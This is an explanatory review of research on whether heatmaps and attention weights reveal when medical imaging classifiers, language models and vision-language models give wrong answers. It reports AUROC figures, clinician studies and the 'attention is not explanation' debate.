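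Before the analysis, the researchers committed to three hypotheses: maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, wrong flags would have lower enrichment than right ones, and adding enrichment to the model's confidence would improve error detection. One measure of confidence was the decision margin, the distance in log-odds between the model's probability for a finding and the threshold for reporting it. The other was mirror agreement, which is high when the model gives nearly the same probability for an X-ray and its mirror image.

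### Similar maps for right and wrong flags

DenseNet-121's maps looked plausible. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, and the median was about 1.6 at every site. But the maps were worse than radiologists at locating disease. Among 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the radiologists' outline in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. Other radiologists, asked to mark one representative point, placed it inside the outline in 88.8% of cases.

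The maps did change between hospitals, but not always as expected. For DenseNet-121, enrichment was significantly lower for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and higher for none. For ViT-B/16 in Hanoi, it was lower for four findings and higher for two. A hospital could use such shifts to detect that its images differ from the training images. Because the direction depends on the finding and the network, a shift doesn't indicate whether the predictions have become less reliable.

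The next table gives each signal's AUROC for separating correct flags from wrong ones. The last two columns show combinations of signals, with weights that the researchers fitted on half of the NIH test patients.

| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror agreement | The same plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
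| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment was at or close to chance except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. The margin is a modest signal, but it was better than enrichment everywhere and doesn't require a heatmap. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins would have reduced this to 42%, and keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced it to 50%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment would have slightly increased the share of wrong flags, from 64% to 65%.

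The Grad-CAM maps of both networks passed the weight-randomisation test but were not useful for finding wrong flags. With random weights in the final layer, the new maps had an average rank correlation with the originals of 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for ViT-B/16.

### How pooling findings can create a signal

For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, enrichment also had an AUROC above chance with LIME (0.600) and SHAP (0.556), so the result was not specific to Grad-CAM. However, these figures pool the flags for all findings. When Chapagai and colleagues calculated the AUROC of Grad-CAM enrichment separately for each finding, the median was 0.53 in Hanoi and 0.51 at the NIH. Much of the difference between the two sites therefore came from pooling.

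A made-up example shows how this can happen. DenseNet-121's maps are usually more concentrated on the chest for an enlarged heart than for infiltration (abnormal material in the lung tissue), with median enrichments of 1.94 and 1.44 at the NIH. Suppose a hospital has 100 flags for each finding, and enrichment is 1.9 for every heart flag and 1.4 for every infiltration flag. If 80 of the heart flags and 20 of the infiltration flags are right, enrichment can't separate right flags from wrong ones within either finding, because all the values are tied. The AUROC for each finding is therefore 0.5.

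For the pooled flags, a random right flag has an enrichment of 1.9 with probability 0.8, and a random wrong flag has 1.4 with probability 0.8. The right flag scores higher with probability 0.64 and ties with probability 0.32. With ties counted as half, AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. At another hospital, where 20 of the heart flags and 80 of the infiltration flags are right, the same calculation gives 0.20. A flag with higher enrichment is now more likely to be wrong, although the maps are identical. In this example, enrichment only shows which finding the flag is for, which the hospital already knows.

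In the real data, DenseNet-121 had enough right and wrong flags to test 20 combinations of finding and site, and enrichment was clearly better than chance in three of them. ViT-B/16 had 23 such combinations, and enrichment was better than chance in none and worse in six. The margin was better than chance in 14 of the 20 combinations for DenseNet-121 and 18 of the 23 for ViT-B/16, so its usefulness does not depend on pooling in the same way. Most of these combinations had few cases, with intervals about 0.2 wide, so the analysis could have missed a weak relation within some findings.

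### A detector with the wrong sign

Even a weak signal can be worth adding to a better one if it contains different information. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each signal a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the flag is right. They fitted one version with the margin and mirror agreement and another that also included enrichment. Adding enrichment produced a gain of at most 0.005 in any of the six combinations of network and site, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011.

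For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646. Among NIH flags with the same confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the regression had given enrichment a negative weight of −0.071. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, so the detector lowered their scores when it should have raised them.

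A hospital with its own labels could correct the sign of the weight by refitting the regression. When the researchers did this on the Hanoi data, the weight became +0.348. The gain in AUROC was still only 0.009, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024, so refitting removed the harm but added little benefit.

Signals other than heatmaps can also transfer badly. Mirror agreement had an AUROC of 0.549 for DenseNet-121's flags at the NIH and 0.489 in Hanoi. The margin alone was the best choice in Hanoi, with an AUROC of 0.685, and adding mirror agreement lowered this to 0.669.

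The cause of the reversal is uncertain, but Chapagai and colleagues think much of it comes from the mix of findings, as in the example with hearts and infiltration. Labels may also contribute, because the text-mined NIH labels miss some real findings. Some flags counted as wrong there are therefore probably right, and their maps may highlight real disease. The images also differ, since all the Hanoi X-rays were taken from back to front, while nearly two in five NIH test images were taken from front to back.

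The researchers also looked at findings that the networks had not reported. For DenseNet-121, higher enrichment, meaning a more concentrated map, made it more likely that the network had missed something. Enrichment's AUROC was therefore below 0.5, at 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. This probably reflects near misses, in which the chest showed evidence of disease that was not quite strong enough to cross the threshold. The margin, which already captures near misses because their scores are close to the threshold, had an AUROC between 0.697 and 0.842.

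Even so, after refitting with local labels, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and new site, the best result for heatmaps in the study. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they suggest that a hospital with local labels would do better to use them to adjust its thresholds and confidence scores.

### Why the map is not a second opinion

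For a network like DenseNet-121, a little algebra shows how closely the map and the prediction are connected. The last convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 10 × 10 positions. Write Aₖ(u) for the value of feature map k at position u. To score a finding, the network averages each feature map over the 100 positions, multiplies the average by a weight wₖ, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

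z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/100) Σᵤ Aₖ(u)

Since the order of addition doesn't matter, one can combine the feature maps at each position first, as M(u) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u), and average over the positions afterwards:

z = b + (1/100) Σᵤ M(u)

M is called the class activation map, and the score is the average of M plus a constant. In a network with this kind of final layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map, up to a constant factor, with the negative values set to zero. A map that shows strong evidence for pneumonia can't independently confirm a high pneumonia score, because the score is computed from the same evidence.

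The score determines the map's average but not its arrangement. On a grid of four positions with b = −1, the maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both average 2 and give a score of 1. Enrichment depends on the arrangement, so the algebra alone does not make it redundant. For flags, its rank correlation with the margin was no stronger than 0.15 in either direction. Enrichment could therefore have added information, but the arrangement was much the same for right and wrong flags. Like a correct flag, a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence in the chest. The algebra does not apply to ViT-B/16, which has a different final layer, but its maps were no better at identifying wrong flags.

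*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) shows how far a model's saliency maps can shift without much effect on its accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a DenseNet-121 trained on chest X-rays, one to move its Grad-CAM maps into the areas experts had outlined and one to move them out. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), the original and the two copies separated ill from healthy patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83. The brightest point of the map was inside the outline in 11% of cases for the original, 58% for the first copy and 3% for the second.

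### Clinicians who see heatmaps

A clinician may notice things that enrichment does not measure, such as a bright spot on the wrong part of a lung. Chapagai and colleagues did not test this, but other researchers have measured what clinicians do when they see a heatmap.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to examine 15 mammograms and grade each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists could open a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions and deliberately made 8 of the 30 wrong. The radiologists gave the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

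Some participants saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a chart of case attributes such as the shape of a mass. The three groups' errors did not differ significantly. Participants opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, so lack of interest doesn't explain this result.

The gap between 78% and 28% may partly reflect the choice of cases. Every participant saw the same wrong suggestions for the same breasts, and those breasts may have been harder to grade. But most of the mistakes were in the direction of the wrong suggestion, which difficulty alone would not explain. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so the study shows how radiologists react to heatmaps but not how informative a model's real heatmaps could be. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study with a similar outcome, in which explanations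 did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' diagnoses.

Real heatmaps were no more helpful on their own in a small study by Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*. Four radiologists classified 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant, and biopsies determined the correct answers. Their average accuracy was 75.0% without help and 75.3% with a heatmap. It rose to 77.8% when they also saw the model's prediction and its probability, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Changes the radiologists made because of the heatmap alone were wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% for other changes.

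The study showed the prediction and its probability together, so it can't separate their effects on the improvement. It also didn't test them without the heatmap, so the improvement doesn't establish that a heatmap works once the model's certainty accompanies it. The radiologists said that both the prediction and the probability influenced their trust, and that a probability of 70% to 80% with a plausible heatmap led them to reconsider. Three of the four also considered the heatmap a useful check on the algorithm, although it had not made them more accurate.

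A study with 35 neurosurgeons added the information in the opposite order, with the model's predictions first and SmoothGrad heatmaps second. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies with clinicians. The neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with the predictions. Adding the heatmaps raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

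*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about 25%. But because the radiologists always saw the plain scan first, a second look at the same image could have improved accuracy and saved time even if the heatmap added nothing. The study had no group that read the plain scans twice, so we can't tell how much of the gain was due to Grad-CAM.

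The study also provides little evidence about catching errors. One version of the model made only seven mistakes on a test set of 912 images, so radiologists relying on it would rarely have been misled. The images came from just 24 patients, so the sample is much smaller than it appears.

Heatmaps often increase trust whether or not they improve decisions. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 studies that directly measured trust found that explanations raised it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed for this purpose, one of which presented contrasting arguments. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model in 86% of cases even when its prediction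 was deliberately wrong. The reviewers rated about 60% of all the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because fewer than ten clinicians took part.

Trust may depend mainly on whether the map matches what the clinician already thinks. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders to 12 British radiographers qualified to write reports. The radiographers first gave their own diagnosis, then saw a Grad-CAM map and finally the model's prediction. On abnormal examinations, they disagreed with the map 45.8% of the time. They trusted the system more when the map agreed more closely with their view of where the problem was, and they almost never said they would change their diagnosis. If a radiographer and a model make the same mistake, a heatmap that highlights the expected place could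 therefore make the radiographer more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

Some explanations may encourage people to look at the image again. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports on people who read chest X-rays with AI advice, some of whom also received explanations meant to make the advice easier to verify. When the advice was wrong, people given these explanations looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the X-ray. They also rejected wrong advice somewhat more often, but the paper reports this difference only descriptively, so it is not yet clear that the extra checking leads to better decisions.

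## Attention weights in language models

People read attention weights over a sentence much as they read a saliency map over an X-ray, and the highlighted words look like the reason for the answer. In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether those words are the real reason, a question of faithfulness that is separate from whether the answer is correct. Later researchers tested whether attention can separate right answers from wrong ones, most of them without looking at which words it highlights.

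### Swapping the weights and keeping the prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied networks with a single attention layer. In these networks, a recurrent encoder processes the text in both directions and produces a hidden state hₜ for each position t. The attention layer gives each position a weight αₜ, and the network computes its output from the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. The tasks were classifying film reviews and news articles, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, answering questions about short passages, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

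If the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with the gradient of the output with respect to each word and with leave-one-out importance, the change in the output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two measures agreed on a little over two thirds of the pairs, where chance would give half. For posts about hockey and baseball, it averaged about 0.1. Average τ between attention and leave-one-out importance ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

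The encoder seems to cause much of the disagreement between attention and gradients. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with one that processes each word separately, τ between the two rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at the word "film" also contains information from the words around it, so a large weight at that position does not mean the word itself mattered.

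Their other test kept the hidden states and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and found them for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the alternative ones highlight "was", but the network gives the review a score of 0.01 for positive sentiment either way. Shuffling the weights changed that score by a median of 0.006.

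This can happen because the weights matter only where the evidence differs between positions. Leaving out constants, the output is σ(Σ αₜsₜ), where αₜ is the attention weight on position t, sₜ is the evidence from the hidden state there, and σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose the encoder has spread the negative tone of the review so widely that sₜ is −4.6 at both "waste" and "was". However the weight is divided between these two positions, the output is σ(−4.6), or about 0.01. The diabetes task fits this account. A few words in the notes are probably enough to identify diabetes, and when the network had predicted diabetes, changing the weights often did change its output.

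In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance to the prediction, regardless of which words those states represent. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. In networks that attend to the sentences of a document, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the prediction unchanged in 86% to 91% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing that sentence still changed the prediction much more often than removing a random one, so the weights carried some information about importance.

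They then removed items from the top of the ranking down until the prediction changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often took fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking took fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and that nobody should treat it as the justification for a decision.

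### What an alternative set of weights proves

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence from correlations but not the argument from swapped weights. A network computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had set that component aside and picked new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. A typical film review has 179 words and the output is one number, so many weightings can be expected to produce the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that an explanation need not be the only one, so finding a second set of weights that supports a prediction doesn't make the first false.

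"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed first checking whether a task needs attention at all. A network that sorted news articles had an F1 score of 0.960 with equal weights on every position and 0.964 with learned weights. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most positive cases and raises few false alarms.) Swapping the weights in such a network reveals little, because they hardly matter. On a diabetes task, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights did help there.

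Next they trained whole networks to copy the original network's predictions while moving their attention weights away from the original's. This partly confirmed the earlier result. On film reviews, one copy had an F1 of 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, although its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. But a copy that had to work for every text at once could not move its weights as far as Jain and Wallace had by treating each text separately.

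Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the copies' weights were as good as the originals' by giving fixed weights to a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows the simpler network's F1 score with three kinds of weights.

| Fixed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
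| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a copy trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on the anaemia task, the original weights were much more useful than the copy's. They highlighted words that matter for the task, even when used by a network that hadn't learned them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what people want from an explanation. Attention can give a plausible account of a prediction, but the successful copies are a reason not to treat it as the one faithful account.

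None of these experiments tested whether attention indicates that an answer is right. Serrano and Smith say that their analysis doesn't use the true labels. Jain and Wallace compared each output with the same network's output under different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter did use labels, but to score whole networks. Their copies make nearly the same predictions as the original, and therefore nearly the same mistakes, with different attention. Any link between attention and mistakes thus depends on how a particular model was trained, and researchers who want to use attention for oversight have to measure it.

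### Measuring how widely attention spreads

An obvious signal to check is how much attention a model pays to the key words in its prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a test in which a model was told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the model gave "Do not" 0.6% of its attention both when it obeyed and when it failed. The forbidden word received 1.2% when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed.

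Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, disregarded the words and measured only the spread of the weights. The attention components of a language model are called heads, and the models in this study have between 448 and 4,096 of them. For each position, a head computes a score xᵢ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The table of all such derivatives, between every weight and every score, is the Jacobian J, and the sum of its diagonal is the trace:

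tr(J) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

The last step works because the weights sum to 1. With four positions and equal weights of 0.25, the trace is 1 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.75. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 1 − 0.9412, or about 0.06. The trace is therefore another measure of spread, and it ranks these two cases in the same order as the attention entropies of 1.39 and 0.17 calculated earlier. It also measures how sensitive the weights are to changes in the scores. Raising a position's score by 0.1 increases its weight by about 0.019 if the weight is 0.25, but by only about 0.003 if it is 0.97.

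The method, HeadEntropy, averages the trace over the tokens in a section of the text, such as the answer, and then over all heads. A lower average predicts a correct answer. Ostmeier and colleagues chose this direction in advance, reasoning that further training should barely change the attention patterns behind an association the model has already learned well. Widely spread attention is easy to change, so it may indicate that the answer does not rest on anything the model has learned well.

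The researchers tested part of this argument on versions of the small model OLMo-2-1B saved at five points in its training. For each pair of consecutive versions, they picked the 100 of 1,000 quiz questions on which the probability of the correct answer had risen most. The trace fell by 0.0035 more on these questions than on questions where the probability had changed little. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance but is tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. The trace also did not rise on questions where the model had got worse, although one might expect it to if spread reflected poor learning.

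Ostmeier and colleagues say that gradient stability only motivates the measure. The trace shows how far the weights would move if the scores changed by a given amount. The change in scores during training depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure. A head with widely spread attention could barely change if almost no gradient reaches it.

### How well the spread predicts right answers

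The argument about training could be wrong and the signal could still work. Ostmeier and colleagues tested it on five models and five datasets: quiz questions (TriviaQA), questions that combine several passages (HotpotQA), medical exam questions (MedMCQA), claims to check against evidence (FEVER) and mathematics problems (MATH). One combination was missing, which left 24. They compared HeadEntropy with six other signals that need no training:

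- Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
- Stated confidence runs from 0 to 100 in this study.
- Attention score is another summary of the attention weights, taken from one layer.
- Mean hidden state is the plain average of the numbers in the last layer's hidden state.
- Lookback Lens compares attention to the supplied text with attention to text the model has just written.
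- ICR follows how information flows into the hidden state from layer to layer.

The table gives AUROC, averaged over the models for each dataset. The last column shows the average over the datasets for one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Signal | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA | FEVER | MATH | Average | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.736 | 0.536 |
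| Attention score | 0.659 | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.549 | 0.882 | 0.685 | 0.501 |
| Stated confidence | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.655 | 0.543 |
| Token entropy | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.646 | 0.723 |
| Mean hidden state | 0.579 | 0.516 | 0.601 | 0.575 | 0.712 | 0.597 | 0.517 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.719 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.376 | 0.586 | 0.516 |
| ICR | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.474 | 0.491 | 0.522 |

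HeadEntropy has the highest average, 0.736, and ranks first or second on every dataset. It beat each of the other signals in 17 to 20 of the 24 combinations. On average, it still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about a quarter of pairs, and on FEVER it does so in more than a third.

The averages also hide large differences between models. HeadEntropy reached 0.80 to 0.82 on the three Qwen3 models and 0.733 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B, where token entropy was the only signal clearly above chance. Someone who chose HeadEntropy for its average would have learned almost nothing about which of Llama's answers to check. Other signals varied even more. ICR was the best signal on Gemma, at 0.773, but scored 0.271 on the smallest Qwen3 model, where it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

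Llama was the only model in the comparison that answered without first writing out its reasoning. Ostmeier and colleagues mention this but leave the cause open, and one model is too few to settle it. Unfinished answers may also play a part. The researchers limited outputs to 768 tokens and removed answers that hit the limit from their training data but not from their test data. A model that reasons at length can run out of tokens before it answers, which counts as an error. If attention is unusually spread out in unfinished text, HeadEntropy would catch these errors without detecting any doubt about the answer, and a reader could spot them without HeadEntropy. This is conjecture, but repeating the comparison on finished answers alone would test it.

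Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a logistic regression that gives each head its own weight. This raised the average AUROC to 0.867 on new questions from the same dataset. On a different dataset, it did no better than the plain average over heads, so the learned weights did not carry over. They report two figures for a hidden-state probe tested on a dataset it was not trained on, 0.739 in the main text and 0.62 in an appendix, so it is unclear whether HeadEntropy matches or beats such probes there.

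### Wrong answers with concentrated attention

Other evidence conflicts with the rule that concentrated attention goes with right answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (Van Dijk, 2026) measures how far each head's weights are from equal, using ln T − H, where T is the number of positions and H is the attention entropy. In the earlier four-position example, this is 0 for the equal weights and 1.22 for the concentrated ones. A logistic regression on these values, trained and tested on the same dataset, reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95 across three models and four datasets. However, the most extreme concentration was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Van Dijk suggests that a model may focus strongly on misleading words.

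This need not contradict HeadEntropy, which averages over all heads. During a wrong answer, attention could be somewhat more spread out in most heads but extremely concentrated in a few heads at a few words, and van Dijk found the extremes mostly at names. Still, one concentrated heatmap is not a sign of a right answer. Van Dijk also found no individual head worth monitoring. No head was selected by the regression on all four datasets, and dropping the 50 heads with the largest coefficients did not lower the AUROC.

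Part of the signal is present before the model starts answering. Van Dijk got an AUROC of 0.767 on quiz questions using only the attention to the question, compared with 0.871 using attention during the answer. The model had not yet written any of its answer, so this part of the signal probably reflects how hard the question is.

How well attention entropy predicts errors also depends on the task. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, computed it at the last token of an answer in three models. When the prompt included a passage with the evidence, wrong answers had higher entropy, and AUROC was between 0.866 and 0.941. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the prompt had no such passage, and AUROC was between 0.489 and 0.603. Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant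 words when the passage supports the answer.

However, the models in this experiment only read answers supplied by the benchmarks. The high figures therefore show that attention can respond to a mismatch between a passage and a supplied answer, but it may respond differently to a model's own mistakes. The best results also came from the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the text, so the entropy may partly reflect superficial differences between the right and wrong answers.

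### Changes in entropy while a model writes

Averaging attention entropy over a whole answer doesn't show how it changes during the answer. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked attention entropy token by token while one model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered science questions (SciQ), mathematics problems (MathQA) and logic puzzles (LogiQA). They measured the entropy at 101 evenly spaced positions in each answer, at a lower, a middle and an upper layer, and took the standard deviation of the 101 values.

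Right and wrong answers differed only modestly in mean entropy, but entropy varied more within wrong answers. For example, an answer with entropies of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and one with entropies of 0.4, 1.6, 0.4, 1.6 both have a mean of 1.0, but their standard deviations are 0 and 0.6. Entropy also fell more clearly towards the end of right answers, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the model settling on its answer.

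They report the difference on the science questions as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random wrong answer varies more than a random right one minus the chance that it varies less. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 turns this into an AUROC for using low variation to predict a right answer. The deltas of 0.42, 0.14 and 0.45 for the lower, middle and upper layers correspond to AUROCs of 0.71, 0.57 and 0.73. The difference was statistically significant on all three datasets at the lower and upper layers. At the middle layer, it was significant on the other two datasets but not on the science questions.

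These figures are close to HeadEntropy's average, and unfinished text can't explain them, because Wang and colleagues left out answers that were cut off or contained no readable choice. But the figures come from one model, and those for the science questions are based on few errors. In the paper's ordinary evaluation, the same model got about 95% of the 1,000 questions right, which would leave around 50 wrong answers. Answer length could also contribute to the results. Sampling 101 positions gives every answer the same number of measurements, but the model has more text to attend to by the end of a longer answer, so the entropy can change more. Wang and colleagues describe their results as associations and make no claim about what causes the errors.

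Attention can thus fail as an explanation and still carry some information about correctness. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights, they moved attention to other words. If the output stays the same after such a shuffle, a heatmap of the weights can't explain it. But shuffling a head's weights doesn't change Σ pᵢ² or the entropy, so it would leave the head's contribution to HeadEntropy unchanged. Any information about correctness lies in how the weights spread and how that spread changes, and a reader looking at highlighted words is unlikely to see either. Even the spread is unreliable, since it gave almost no information about whether Llama's answers were correct and had practically no relation to correctness in models that answer questions about images.

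## Attention maps in models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. It divides the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and feeds these lists into a language model along with the words of the question. As the language model writes, its attention heads assign weights to both patches and words, and the patch weights can be displayed as a heatmap over the image. The heatmap seems to show where the model is looking, so people tend to trust an answer about a dog if the bright area closely matches the dog.

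Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in training. In *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning*, they add random noise to a model's representation of the image, but less when attention entropy is low, because they take low entropy as a sign of confidence. They also warn that a large attention weight can fall on a patch with no useful content.

Mann and colleagues use the term "Attention-Confidence Assumption" for the belief that a model's answer is more trustworthy if the model concentrates its attention on the region the question is about. They tested it in May 2026 with a set of measurements they named the VLM Reliability Probe. A month later, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) reported the same experiments in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, with some different figures.

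### Two measures of focus

The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They made one heatmap per layer by averaging the attention weights over all heads and all answer tokens, then rescaling the patch weights to sum to 1.

Their first measure, spatial entropy, is the attention entropy of this heatmap. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches, so its spatial entropy can range from 0, when one patch gets all the attention, to ln 576, or about 6.36, when every patch gets the same amount. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of patches sharing the attention equally, which is about 90 for an entropy of 4.5 and 1.4 for an entropy of 0.32.

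For the second measure, the researchers kept only the patches with the strongest attention, using a threshold of 30% of the total, and counted the separate clusters that these patches form on the grid. They subtracted one from the count, so a map with one bright area scores 0 and a map with three bright areas scores 2.

The researchers calculated both measures for 3,090 questions. Of these, 1,000 came from the hardest version of POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. Another 90 were open-ended questions from LLaVA-Bench, and they wrote the remaining 2,000 themselves, half about counting and half about spatial relations. To compare other signals, they also used 5,000 questions each from VQAv2, which covers everyday scenes, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image.

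### Focus at chance level

The point-biserial correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the cluster count (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for spatial entropy (95% interval −0.047 to 0.024). If entropy has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, even a correlation of −0.047 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.53. Using a different clustering method changed the correlations by at most about 0.01.

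A single number might discard useful information, so Mann and colleagues also trained classifiers on the attention maps. One classifier used 11 features, including the entropy and fragmentation of each layer's map, and was trained on answers labeled right or wrong. It correctly classified 52% to 55% of answers, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50% if right and wrong answers were equally common.

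The other was a neural network that received all 32 of LLaVA's maps in full, or 18,432 numbers per question. It reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE, compared with 0.504 for spatial entropy and 0.501 for the cluster count. Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but a person who checks whether a map looks sharp will miss it. Unlike the two simple measures, the network also received the location of the attention, which may partly explain its better result.

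The result for PaliGemma is less extreme than the headline correlations. When the researchers used only the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, the best combination of attention features explained less than 1% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but 8% for PaliGemma, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. This correlation is probably too high because it comes from the best of several attempts, but it is not negligible compared with the 0.43 for self-consistency in the same study.

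The next table compares the signals' AUROC on POPE. Output confidence is the probability the model assigned to its answer, and self-consistency uses ten runs per question.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial entropy and cluster count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Token entropy | 0.502 | 0.521 | 0.508 |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
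| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Mann and colleagues also list a "truth margin" with AUROCs between 0.634 and 0.722. It measures how far a layer favours the right answer over the strongest wrong one, so computing it requires already knowing the right answer.

The gap between output confidence and self-consistency is hard to explain. When a model answers a yes/no question in one word, the share of ten runs that agree roughly estimates the probability it gives that word, so the two signals should rank answers similarly. The models may have written other words before the answer, or the researchers' measure of confidence may have lost information. Until the gap is explained, the poor results for confidence on POPE are only weak evidence that confidence is useless.

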